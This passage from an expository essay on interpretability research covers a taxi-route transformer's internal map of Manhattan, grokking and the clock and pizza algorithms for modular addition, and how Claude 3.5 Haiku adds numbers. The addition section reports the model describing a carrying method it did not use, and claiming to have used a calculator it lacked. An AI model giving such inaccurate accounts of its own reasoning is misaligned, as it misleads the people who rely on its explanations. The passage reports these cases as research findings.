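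Occasional random errors don't seem to explain this. When the researchers randomly changed moves in valid routes, at the network's error rate, the program drew a map much closer to the real Manhattan.

Most of the Othello results agreed with the evidence from inside the networks. The network trained on random games, whose board researchers had read and edited, scored 0.98 for compression and at least 0.99 for distinction. It still played almost entirely legal games when the team replaced half of its moves. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when the team replaced a tenth of its moves with random ones. The team also gave language models clues about how three people were seated. GPT-4, a leading model in 2024, solved every puzzle whose clues settled the answer, but scored only 0.21 for compression when different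 clues left the same arrangements open.

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn't have a coherent understanding* (2024), a news article about the study, says the taxi model gives directions "without having formed an accurate internal map of the city". The tests can't establish this. Under Vafa and colleagues' definition, a network has recovered the map if it accepts exactly the legal sequences of moves, regardless of its internal states. Illegal routes could come from an inaccurate internal map, or from an accurate one combined with poor tracking of the taxi's position.

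### Intersections, streets and a compass

Beckmann and colleagues examined the random-walk network to find out which it was. They averaged the residual stream over many visits to each intersection $v$ and subtracted the average over all positions:

$$u_v = c_v - \bar{c}.$$

The difference $u_v$ is the intersection's feature. On new rides, they compared the stream at layer 18 with the average for each intersection and took the closest as the taxi's position. This method correctly identified 99.6 per cent of the 4,497 testable intersections on at least 90 per cent of visits. This result alone doesn't contradict the earlier study, which had also found the taxi's position in this network with a probe. The new evidence comes mainly from interventions.

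One of these moves the taxi to a different place on the internal map. Suppose intersections X and T are both one move from the goal, but X is south of it and T is west of it. From X the taxi should go north, and from T it should go east. The researchers gave the network a ride that ends at X, then subtracted X's feature and added T's at layer 11:

$$h' = h + 1.5\,u_T - 1.5\,u_X.$$

With the edit, the network output the move that leads from T to the goal in 93 per cent of 200 such scenes. It never did so without the edit, and an edit using random intersections produced that move in only 8 per cent of scenes. Across the whole city, the edit worked at least once for 99.3 per cent of the testable intersections, and it worked in most scenes for 94 per cent of them.

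The team also tested whether the network had learned the streets between intersections. They put the average state for each intersection through the network's output step. For 99.4 per cent of intersections, the moves with more than a 1 per cent probability were exactly the legal ones. A list of legal moves doesn't show where each one leads, so in the street test they added an intersection's feature to an otherwise averaged prompt, gave the network a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersection features grew most. The correct next intersection's feature grew most for 76.6 per cent of 8,934 streets and was among the top five for 93.3 per cent.

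Beckmann and colleagues also trained a linear probe for each of the eight directions to predict the next intersection from the network's state on ordinary rides. These probes were right for 89.2 per cent of legal moves from intersections left out of their training. Some of that success may come from the features also encoding latitude and longitude, since a probe for "north" could partly learn how far a typical street goes. The street test is better evidence because the network itself has to combine the move with the intersection, but the test's results vary between networks. On a smaller random-walk network that navigates better, the correct intersection was in the top five for only 39.7 per cent of streets. The researchers conclude that success on this test is evidence that a network encodes streets, but failure isn't evidence that it doesn't.

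The network also represents the direction of the goal, in what the researchers call a goal compass. They sorted states into 16 groups by that direction and averaged each group. If $\theta_b$ is the direction for group $b$ and $\mu_b$ its average state, the compass has two axes:

$$v_{\cos} = \sum_b \cos(\theta_b)\,\mu_b, \qquad v_{\sin} = \sum_b \sin(\theta_b)\,\mu_b.$$

Measuring a state along both axes gave an angle typically within 18 degrees of the true direction. When the team set the compass to a direction of their choice, the taxi travelled that way over the next twelve moves, again with a median error of about 18 degrees. Removing the compass left more than 99 per cent of moves legal, but the share of rides that reached a goal 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94 to 23 per cent. So the network's ability to follow the streets and its ability to head towards a goal rely on different internal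 states.

The network works out its current position from its estimates earlier in the ride, rather than recomputing the whole route from the list of moves. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the earlier positions from its activations lowered the accuracy of its current position estimate from 99.8 to 14.8 per cent. Keeping the last six positions and erasing the rest gave an accuracy of 91.7 per cent. Erasing the features for the earlier moves made almost no difference. This method is efficient, but a mistake in one estimate can affect later ones.

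### How a good map leads to illegal moves

The random pairs of intersections in the 2024 study were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 for the pairs in training. Beckmann and colleagues generated new rides between such random pairs. The taxi reached its goal on 81 per cent of these rides and made an illegal move on 8.5 per cent. More than half of the illegal moves came when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. Only 0.1 per cent of positions in rides like those in training meet both conditions.

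In these situations the position signal, the strength with which the network represents the true intersection, becomes much weaker. Replacing the destination with a more distant one was also enough to weaken it in 86.5 per cent of cases, and the researchers don't know what purpose this serves. Other activity in the same part of the residual stream, which they call noise, grows as the ride goes on.

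A weak signal is dangerous because the intersections are stored in superposition. Their 4,516 features lie mostly within 244 of the stream's 1,600 dimensions, and the angle between a feature and its nearest neighbour averages only 48 degrees. Let $w$ be the strength of the true position signal, $\theta$ the angle between the true feature and a wrong one, and $n$ the noise in the wrong feature's direction. The wrong intersection's activity is

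$$s = w\cos\theta + n,$$

so it overtakes the true one when $n > w(1 - \cos\theta)$. Suppose the cosine is 0.65. With a signal of 400, it takes noise of 140 for the wrong intersection to win, but with a signal of 200, noise of 70 is enough. For a feature with a cosine of only 0.1, it would still take 180. As the signal weakens, intersections with similar features therefore take over first.

Similar features usually belong to intersections with the same legal moves. Manhattan's intersections have 104 sets of legal moves, and 91 per cent of intersections have a feature closer to the average for their own set than to the average for any other. If the network confuses two intersections with the same legal moves, its next move is still legal, and the earlier positions can help it recover the correct location. On these difficult rides, the feature for a wrong intersection was the most active at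 about 1.5 per cent of steps, and the network recovered within five moves in 68 per cent of those cases. When the signal weakens further, the feature for an intersection with different legal moves can become the most active and promote a move that doesn't exist where the taxi is.

This grouping probably began as a simple way to predict legal moves. In a smaller network that the researchers followed through training, the features gave the full set of legal moves for 98 per cent of intersections after 3,000 steps, but only 22 per cent of intersections could be identified reliably. Keyon Vafa and other colleagues had seen similar grouping in 2025 with a test called the inductive bias probe and regarded it as a weakness. In the taxi network, the grouping makes mistakes more likely because it brings features close together, but it also makes many of those mistakes harmless.

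Several interventions support this account. When the team weakened the position signal and added noise on rides where the network had its position right, the network began to make illegal moves. They also pushed correct states towards a particular wrong intersection. At the strongest setting, 48 per cent of the network's choices became illegal, but all of these were legal at the intersection they had pushed it towards, so the network was applying its map to the wrong place. This also suggests why the random slips in the 2024 study produced a better map than the network did, since a random change to a move doesn't imitate a taxi that has lost track of its position.

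The researchers then tried to repair the failures. They sorted 1,681 illegal moves by the network's state just before each one, and removed the noise while keeping the true position signal.

| State before the illegal move | Share of illegal moves | Illegal probability removed with the noise |
|---|---|---|
| An intersection with a partly similar feature is most active | 25% | 80% |
| The true intersection is most active, but others promote illegal moves | 24% | 90% |
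| The signal is very weak, and an unrelated intersection is most active | 29% | 63% |
| A feature that promotes stopping is active, with unusually high noise | 16% | 74% |

In most of the remaining cases, the network happened to sample a move with a tiny probability. A simpler repair, adding the true intersection's feature after every move, raised the share of rides without an illegal move from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. Success on heavy detours rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent, and the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. These repairs require someone who knows where the taxi is, so they help diagnose the problem but aren't a practical fix. They also leave many of the failures uncorrected. Either adding the feature at one layer is too crude, or the network has other problems that a stronger position signal doesn't solve.

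### What the compression test measures

The network can fail a compression test even when its internal map places the ends of two routes at the same intersection. Beckmann and colleagues read the position at the end of both routes in 146 pairs, and every reading was correct, including those for the 94 pairs that failed. The disagreement in the failed pairs therefore arose later, in the continuations.

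To test this, they took 60 pairs of twelve-move routes and changed only the destination. The compression score was 0.983 when the destination was one to four moves away, but 0.167 when it was 61 to 99 moves away. Yet across all distances, both routes decoded to the correct intersection in 419 of the 420 combinations of pair and distance. The rate of illegal moves also rose, from 0.06 to 9.18 per thousand.

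Some of the drop occurs because longer continuations give the network more chances to fail. The median continuation grew fivefold, from 17 moves to 85. If the network had stayed equally reliable at each move, and failures were independent, the score would have fallen only to about $0.983^5 = 0.92$. Most of the drop must therefore come from moves that are harder to get right, which fits the weaker position signal on long rides.

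The forced detours work in a similar way. A single forced move doesn't disturb the position signal more than an ordinary move does. But the network's least likely legal move almost always leads away from the goal, so many such moves in a row take the taxi far from the goal on a very unusual route.

A high compression score can mislead as well. The smaller network scored 0.40 early in training, when fewer than 2 per cent of its rides stayed on real streets. A network can produce the same wrong continuations for two routes, so the test is informative only if the network already navigates reasonably well.

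### Different routes and a different training objective

Only the random-walk network has a good map. Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the other two and could reliably identify only 12.7 per cent of intersections in the shortest-path network and 17.1 per cent in the traffic network. For these two networks, the results of inspection and output tests largely agree. Both still have a working goal compass, which may help explain how they find good routes without a good map. The percentages probably understate how much information the networks contain, because a linear probe read positions from the shortest-path network much better than the averaged features did. But edits based on that probe were less successful at changing the taxi's position.

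The random-walk network had far more training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of route. *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison between networks of the same size, each trained on a million small grids with new names for the intersections every time. The network trained on random walks formed a grid of coordinates in its middle layers and grouped places by their available moves in its last layers. From layer 8 on, the researchers could erase its record of past directions without affecting its answers. Networks trained to find shortest paths relied on that record in every layer. The tasks also differed, but a plausible reason for the result is that random walks reach places from many sides, while shortest paths leave much of the map unexplored.

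Changing what a network has to predict can help too. An ordinary transformer can look up any earlier move, so it has no strong reason to summarise the ride in its current state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added a small network that receives only the transformer's current final-layer state and the next token, and has to predict the transformer's next state. They trained both together to minimise

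$$L = L_{\text{token}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{state}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{output}}.$$

The terms measure the error in predicting the next token, the error in predicting the next state, and how much the predicted state would change the model's probabilities for the following token. The transformer can reduce the second error by putting everything that matters for the rest of the ride into its current state. The extra network isn't needed after training.

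On random walks through Manhattan, this raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and the share of valid routes with 75 per cent random detours from 85 to 95 per cent. The map reconstructed from the network's routes also had fewer false streets. Training for longer may matter as much as the new objective. Teoh and colleagues went through the data six times, while the 2024 study did so once, and their ordinary network already did better than the original despite being smaller. They also tried training a network to predict several moves at once, which also achieved 95 per cent on detours but didn't improve compression.

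Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify almost every intersection from the internal activity of both smaller networks, but their probes for streets were right for 94.8 per cent of moves with the new objective and 81.9 per cent without it. The wrong intersection was most active at 0.24 per cent of steps with the new objective, 0.56 per cent with ordinary training and 1.52 per cent in the original large network. The large network's map was equally readable, so a readable map doesn't guarantee that a network will use it reliably.

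A better training objective can do little when the routes are uninformative. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, trained networks on the shortest paths to predict up to eight moves ahead, with extra terms that keep their predicted states close to real ones. Compression rose only from 0.108 to 0.143. In separate tests on small graphs, predicting several moves without the extra terms made illegal shortcuts slightly more likely, because it pulled together states that lead to the same place even when the steps between differ. The extra terms reduced this side effect but did not eliminate it.

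### Does the network understand Manhattan?

The two teams disagree partly because they apply different standards. Vafa and colleagues want to know whether someone could rely on a network's routes as a guide to the city. By that standard their conclusion stands, because the routes imply streets that don't exist, and finding a better map inside the network doesn't correct the routes. Low scores on their tests were also a useful warning. The networks that scored lowest were the ones that broke down after a few detours, and later inspection found that their internal maps were poor too.

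Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, define a world model by what a network represents internally, and contrast this with defining it by behaviour. Their reason is close to Block's: a lookup table could predict every position in noughts and crosses without modelling the game. Under their definition, a simple function must be able to read the state of the world from the network's activations, and further conditions exclude trivial cases. The random-walk network does well by this standard. But the definition covers only how the network represents the current state, not the effects of actions, so it barely addresses whether the network knows where the streets lead.

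Queloz and Beckmann call the taxi network's failure misrecruitment, meaning that the network has a sound map and activates it but applies it to the wrong position. They distinguish the depth of a model's understanding, which grows with the accuracy and generality of what it has learned, from its hold, which is how reliably this knowledge controls the output. The distinction affects how to repair a model. Since this network already has a map, it might improve most from practice on long rides to distant destinations, whereas a network without a map would have to learn one.

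A sceptic can reply that this makes understanding too easy to attribute. On accounts like Hills's, understanding something includes being able to apply it to similar cases, and a long ride through Manhattan is surely similar to a short one. Freeborn's definition also requires that the system can use its model to derive the answer. If every failure were blamed on poor use of good knowledge, no output could count against a claim of understanding. Beckmann and colleagues partly avoid this problem because their account makes predictions that could have failed. Strengthening the position signal might have done nothing, and the illegal moves might also have been illegal at the wrong intersection.

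People can also know a city well and still get lost in it. A driver who had memorized the map perfectly would have trouble after 60 turns with the windows covered. The network travels in roughly this way, since it receives no street signs or other cues about its location. But a driver who tried to turn into a wall would notice the mistake, whereas the network gets no signal that a street it has chosen doesn't exist. It is fair to say that the random-walk network understands how Manhattan's streets connect, for rides like those it was trained on. On longer rides the network still has the map, but a user can't rely on it to track its location.

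## The rule a small network learned for clock arithmetic

A street map has to record every street separately, because one street gives little information about where the next one leads. But someone who can add doesn't need to memorize every sum, because one rule produces all the answers. Researchers have followed a small network as it went from memorized answers to such a rule for clock arithmetic, and have worked out the rule from the network's weights.

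The task is addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours numbered 0 to 112. If a sum is 113 or more, you subtract 113, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 entries.

### A late jump in accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on part of such a table and tested them on the rest. Each number had its own arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 56 comes after 55. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, with half the table as training data. Within 1,000 training steps, the network got almost all its training examples right. On the other half, it did little better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000.

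The team called this grokking, after Robert Heinlein's word for an alien kind of deep understanding. According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

The jump did not occur for $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97, where the network only memorised its examples, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. When a late jump does occur, it doesn't prove that the network has found a rule like the one a person would use. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delayed improvement in much simpler statistical methods, including linear regression, so researchers have to look inside a network to find out what it has learned.

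### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for addition modulo 113. They trained a single-layer transformer on 30 per cent of the table, about 3,830 sums. It soon got all of these right, but its accuracy on the other sums stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then rose to nearly 100 per cent.

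The algorithm they found places the numbers on circles. On a circle with frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents the angle by the coordinates of the point, $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, which it looks up in its embedding, the learned table that turns each token into a list of numbers. It does the same for $b$. If $\alpha$ is the angle of $a$ and $\beta$ the angle of $b$, the attention and MLP layers then combine the coordinates according to the angle-addition identities:

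$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\,\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\,\sin\beta,$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\,\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\,\sin\beta.$$

The output weights compare the result with every candidate answer $c$, whose angle is $\gamma$, using a third identity:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\,\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\,\sin\gamma.$$

Since $\alpha+\beta-\gamma$ equals $2\pi k(a+b-c)/113$, this is largest when $c$ is the right answer. The network adds up the values from several circles, so that

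$$\text{score}(c) \propto \sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right).$$

Take 55 + 71 on the circle with $k = 1$, where neighbouring numbers are about 3.19 degrees apart. The number 55 sits at 175.2 degrees, with coordinates (−0.997, 0.083), and 71 sits at 226.2 degrees, with coordinates (−0.692, −0.722). The identities give

$$(-0.997)(-0.692) - (0.083)(-0.722) = 0.750,$$

$$(0.083)(-0.692) + (-0.997)(-0.722) = 0.662.$$

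These are the coordinates of the point at 41.4 degrees, the position of 13. The two angles add up to 401.4 degrees, a full turn plus 41.4. The network doesn't have to check whether the sum has passed 113, because a full turn brings the point back to the same place.

The identities require multiplying a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$, but most of a network's operations only add. Attention, however, multiplies what a head reads from a token by the weight it gives that token. In two of the network's four heads, both factors were waves of the same frequency, so their product contained the terms the identities need. The other two heads mainly made the waves stronger.

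### Why one circle is not enough

With $k = 1$, the right answer to 55 + 71, which is 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 both score 0.9985. A tiny disturbance could make one of them score higher than 13. Choosing a different frequency doesn't help. Because 113 is prime, every frequency puts the 113 numbers on the same 113 points in a different order, so two wrong answers always score 0.9985. With $k = 14$, they are 5 and 21.

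Combining circles solves the problem because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. The network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. These are the scores of four candidates for 55 + 71 if all five circles count equally:

| Candidate | $k=14$ | $k=35$ | $k=41$ | $k=42$ | $k=52$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
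| 14 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 29 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

No wrong candidate does better than 29, so the lead has grown from 0.0015 to 2.41.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proved that the number of randomly chosen frequencies a network needs to score the correct answer comfortably above the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The number of frequencies in their trained networks also grew at about that rate. They occasionally found networks that used only one frequency, but only at the edge of the range of training settings they searched.

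### Evidence that the network works this way

A Fourier transform breaks a sequence into waves and measures the strength of each frequency. Nanda and colleagues applied it to the embedding across the 113 numbers. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies were notably strong, and later parts of the network used five of them. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if the network had stored an unstructured table of memorised answers.

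The same five frequencies appeared in the weights that lead from the MLP neurons to the output scores. These weights consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. Along these directions, $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$ explained 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in the neurons' activity. The network assigns about 1.4 million scores, one for each candidate answer to each sum, and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of their variation.

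A good fit could still miss what matters for the answers, so the researchers removed parts of the computation. When they took the ten directions out of the MLP layer's activity, the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) rose from almost zero to 5.27. That is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving every candidate the same probability. When they removed everything except the five frequencies from the output scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so what they had removed was evidently slight noise. Few circuits pass both tests so clearly. The circuit in the film-review model, for example, reproduced only part of a planted name's effect.

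Four more networks with different random starting weights gave the same results, using three or four frequencies each. So did all the networks that generalised after training with weight decay on other amounts of data or other moduli. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes the same late jump and the same identities in an image-generating model that received the numbers as pictures.

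### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they measured two losses in saved copies of the network from earlier in training. The loss on the training sums with the five frequencies removed shows how well the network does without the circuit. The loss with only the five frequencies left shows how well the circuit does alone.

During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the sums it was trained on. Its training loss fell just as much with the five frequencies removed, so it wasn't using them. From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit was forming, though the ordinary accuracy figures hardly changed. Removing the frequencies increasingly hurt the network's performance on sums it had already memorised, so it was gradually switching to the circuit even for those. From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers, and its accuracy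 on new sums rose sharply.

The test scores therefore jumped after the network had built the circuit, when the memorised answers no longer interfered with it. For thousands of epochs, a developer who looked only at test scores would have concluded that the network had learned nothing general. But the researchers couldn't have used these measurements to predict when the jump would come, because the measurements rely on frequencies identified in the finished network, and they had no other way to predict it.

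*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) finds traces of the algorithm even in networks that never generalise. It studies simple networks without attention, some of them trained on so many false answers that they got only 0.4 per cent of sums right. The researchers extracted the positions of the waves from the weights and used them to build idealised networks, which got 95.8 per cent right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. But the researchers themselves supplied the clean form that made the waves useful. A network that needs an investigator to complete its computation can't yet derive the answers itself, so it fails the last of Freeborn's conditions for understanding.

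### Why the rule wins

The main reason for the switch seems to be weight decay, a training method that pulls every weight towards zero. A network that memorises needs larger weights as the number of examples grows, whereas the general circuit needs weights of about the same size for any number of examples. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) argues that with enough data, the circuit can get the training examples right with smaller weights than memorisation needs, so weight decay strengthens the circuit and weakens memorisation.

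Nanda and colleagues' experiments with different amounts of data support this. Networks trained on 60 per cent or more of the table generalised at once, while those trained on 10 or 20 per cent still hadn't after 40,000 epochs. With modulus 53, where the table has only 2,809 sums, the usual weight decay was too weak for networks to generalise, but five times as much was enough.

The efficiency account also led to two testable predictions. If a network that has grokked continues training on a much smaller set of examples, memorising becomes more efficient again, and the network should return to it (ungrokking). With an intermediate amount of data, a network should become only partly accurate on new cases (semi-grokking). Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed both effects.

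Grokking can occur without weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their division example, though elsewhere they found that it more than halved the data needed compared with most other methods they tried. Nanda and colleagues got grokking only with weight decay or a substitute such as dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training. The initial size of the weights also matters. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, controlled it to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on arithmetic.

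### Clocks and pizzas

Other networks reach the same accuracy differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two kinds of one-layer transformer on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, while the other gave every token the same fixed weight and so couldn't use attention to multiply. Both learned the task perfectly and arranged the numbers on circles, but only the network with ordinary attention seemed to add angles as described above, a method the researchers call the clock algorithm.

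The other network used what they call the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers. Imagine an ordinary clock face. The midpoint between 2 and 4 lies on the line from the centre to 3, and so does the midpoint between 1 and 5. The midpoint between 8 and 10 lies on the opposite side, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, so every midpoint on the line through 3 and 9 stands for the answer 6. Other answers have their own lines, and the regions around the lines look like slices of pizza. In symbols, the midpoint is

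$$\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\left(\cos\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\; \sin\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right).$$

Its direction gives half the angle of the sum, so the network has to double it. It can do this without multiplying $a$ by $b$, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and absolute values are easy to build from a standard MLP layer. The resulting score on each circle is

$$\left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c)).$$

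The clock algorithm's score lacks the first factor. That factor is a weakness because it shrinks to zero when $a$ and $b$ are opposite each other on the circle. On the clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the centre, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

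Zhong and colleagues used three tests based on the formulas to tell the algorithms apart. First, they checked whether the score of the right answer depends on the distance between $a$ and $b$. It depended strongly on distance in the network with fixed attention and much less in the one with ordinary attention. Second, they measured how the scores respond to small changes in the representation of either number. If only the midpoint matters, the same change to $a$ or to $b$ must have the same effect. The similarity of the two effects was 99 per cent with fixed attention and 33 per cent with ordinary attention. Third, they reduced the embedding to a single circle. The pizza formula then explained 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula explained 75 per cent.

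The researchers also trained networks with a mix of fixed and ordinary attention. As the share of ordinary attention increased, the networks switched fairly abruptly from pizza to clock, and some seemed to use both at once. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks with perfect accuracy passed a strict test for circular embeddings, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. Some of the others had arranged the numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the methods these networks used for later study.

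Nobody had explained how the MLP layer in the pizza algorithm doubles the angle. According to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), the original study only confirmed that it does, by running the layer on every possible input.

### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one method. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. A prime such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors like this. But a neuron tuned to one frequency is active only when the answer is in a certain region of that frequency's circle, which narrows down the candidates, and neurons tuned to other frequencies narrow them further. The researchers found this pattern in clock networks,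 pizza networks and networks without attention, with up to four layers.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) studied all the neurons tuned to the same frequency as a group. They compared hundreds of circuits and found that networks with fixed attention and networks with trainable attention form representations of equivalent shape. They conclude that both kinds of network use the same algorithm.

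Part of this dispute is about how finely to distinguish algorithms. McCracken and colleagues say that the same search procedure can run on different data structures, and that clock and pizza circuits may differ in their details in the same way. An engineer might care about those details because they affect which sums a damaged network gets wrong. But the similarities matter more for judging understanding. Both kinds of network arrange the numbers in a circle, as the sums require, and combine several partial answers.

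### Does the network grasp a principle?

Beckmann and Queloz think it does. In their view, the circuit unites thousands of separate facts under one principle, compresses them and extends to sums the network never saw, as unification accounts of understanding require. The trigonometric identities it relies on are also true, which satisfies philosophers who hold that one can't understand something through falsehoods. The network still has to store where each of the 113 numbers sits on each circle, but it no longer stores any sums. The circuit is much closer to a single rule than Othello-GPT's many local ones, and the removal tests show that the network's answers depend on it.

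A sceptic can compare the network to a mechanical clock. If the clock's hour hand is at 10 and moves on by three hours, it ends at 1. The gears work for every starting hour and store no sums, yet nobody thinks a clock understands addition. One difference is that a clockmaker designed the gears, whereas the network's circuit emerged from examples. Pritchard holds that understanding has to come from a suitable source, so on his view this difference could count in the network's favour. Kvanvig holds that only the resulting organisation matters, so on his view a defender would have to say what the network's organisation has that the clock's lacks.

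The network also has few of the abilities that Hills associates with understanding. It can't explain an answer, and it can't apply what it has learned to a clock with 12 hours. It resembles the many pupils who learn to do long division without knowing why it works. It uses the angle-addition identities, but there is no sign that it represents any reason they hold.

Nothing in the network ties it to addition in particular, either. Power and colleagues point out that addition modulo 96 and multiplication modulo 97, leaving out zero, have the same table with the symbols renamed. A network trained on one could therefore be used for the other if someone relabelled its inputs and outputs. This counts against saying that the network knows what numbers are, but not against saying that it grasps how the entries in its table are connected.

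Beckmann and Queloz accept a further limit, which they describe using a distinction from the psychology of intelligence. A model has crystallised understanding if it applies a principle it learned in training, and fluid understanding if it can work out a new principle while dealing with a new problem. The standard test of fluid understanding is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, which François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "blue pixels fall until they hit a red one", and apply it to a new grid.

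The addition network has only the crystallised kind. Its weights are fixed, and it can't take in examples of another operation. Some critics hold that such stored procedures don't amount to intelligence, however general they are. Beckmann and Queloz reply that a stored procedure can still embody a grasp of structure. That seems right, since people can understand a method they learned at school without ever inventing one. But the training procedure found the network's rule, by adjusting the weights over thousands of passes through the data, and the finished network can only apply it. The discovery of the rule through grokking is therefore not evidence of fluid understanding.

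## Addition in large language models

A language model is trained on ordinary text with sums scattered through it, whereas the clock-arithmetic network was trained only on sums. The language model must also use the same weights for addition as for everything else. It might learn one rule for addition, several methods that each work for some sums, or both.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "calc: 36+59=" and, as in the medical case, built an attribution graph for its answer, 95. To see what each feature responds to, they plotted its activity on a grid of all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for last digits appears as regularly spaced dots.

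The graph contains two paths. One uses approximate sizes. A feature for adding something near 57 leads to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other path uses only last digits. A feature for adding a 6 to a 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5.

Neither path gives the answer alone. The estimate of 92 is off by 3, and twenty of the possible sums end in 5, but 95 is the closest of these to 92. The last digit can correct an estimate that is off by as much as 4 in either direction. This method also works without carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, because the estimate already reflects the full size of both numbers.

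The model has evidently memorised the table of one-digit sums, as many people do, and it uses the entries in many contexts. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active on an astronomical table where an observation starts at minute 6 and should last about 39 minutes, and on a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. They don't yet know how the model recognises that such a text calls for addition.

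### The model's account of its method

The researchers also asked Claude how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation showed the same features for rough sizes and last digits as before.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, which mostly describe the school method, but learns to add through training that strengthens whatever produces the right answer. Its explanation therefore need not match how it adds. Queloz and Beckmann take this as an example of two abilities that usually occur together in people but can rely on separate mechanisms in a model.

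Claude's reply is therefore good evidence that it can describe column addition, but poor evidence that it added the numbers that way. The graph leaves part of the computation unexplained, and that part could in principle include a carrying step. But the reply mentions neither of the paths that the researchers found.

Some of the model's accounts are accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the graph showed that it had used the square root of 64, as it wrote. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, it wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the graph suggested that it had guessed. Anyone who knows how the model runs can reject that explanation, but carrying the one is a plausible way to reach 95, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt that account without examining the model's internal computation.

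### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for the procedure that four open models use for arithmetic: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They tested addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with numbers small enough to be single tokens. They found a circuit by swapping activations between prompts. It retained 96 per cent of the models' performance when they replaced all activity outside it with average activity. In the later MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough.

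The researchers then plotted when these neurons are active. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 responds to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. It helps produce the answer to 226 − 68, which is 158. Other neurons respond when the first number is even or when it falls in a certain range. The team defined several types of such rules, or heuristics, and an automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type.

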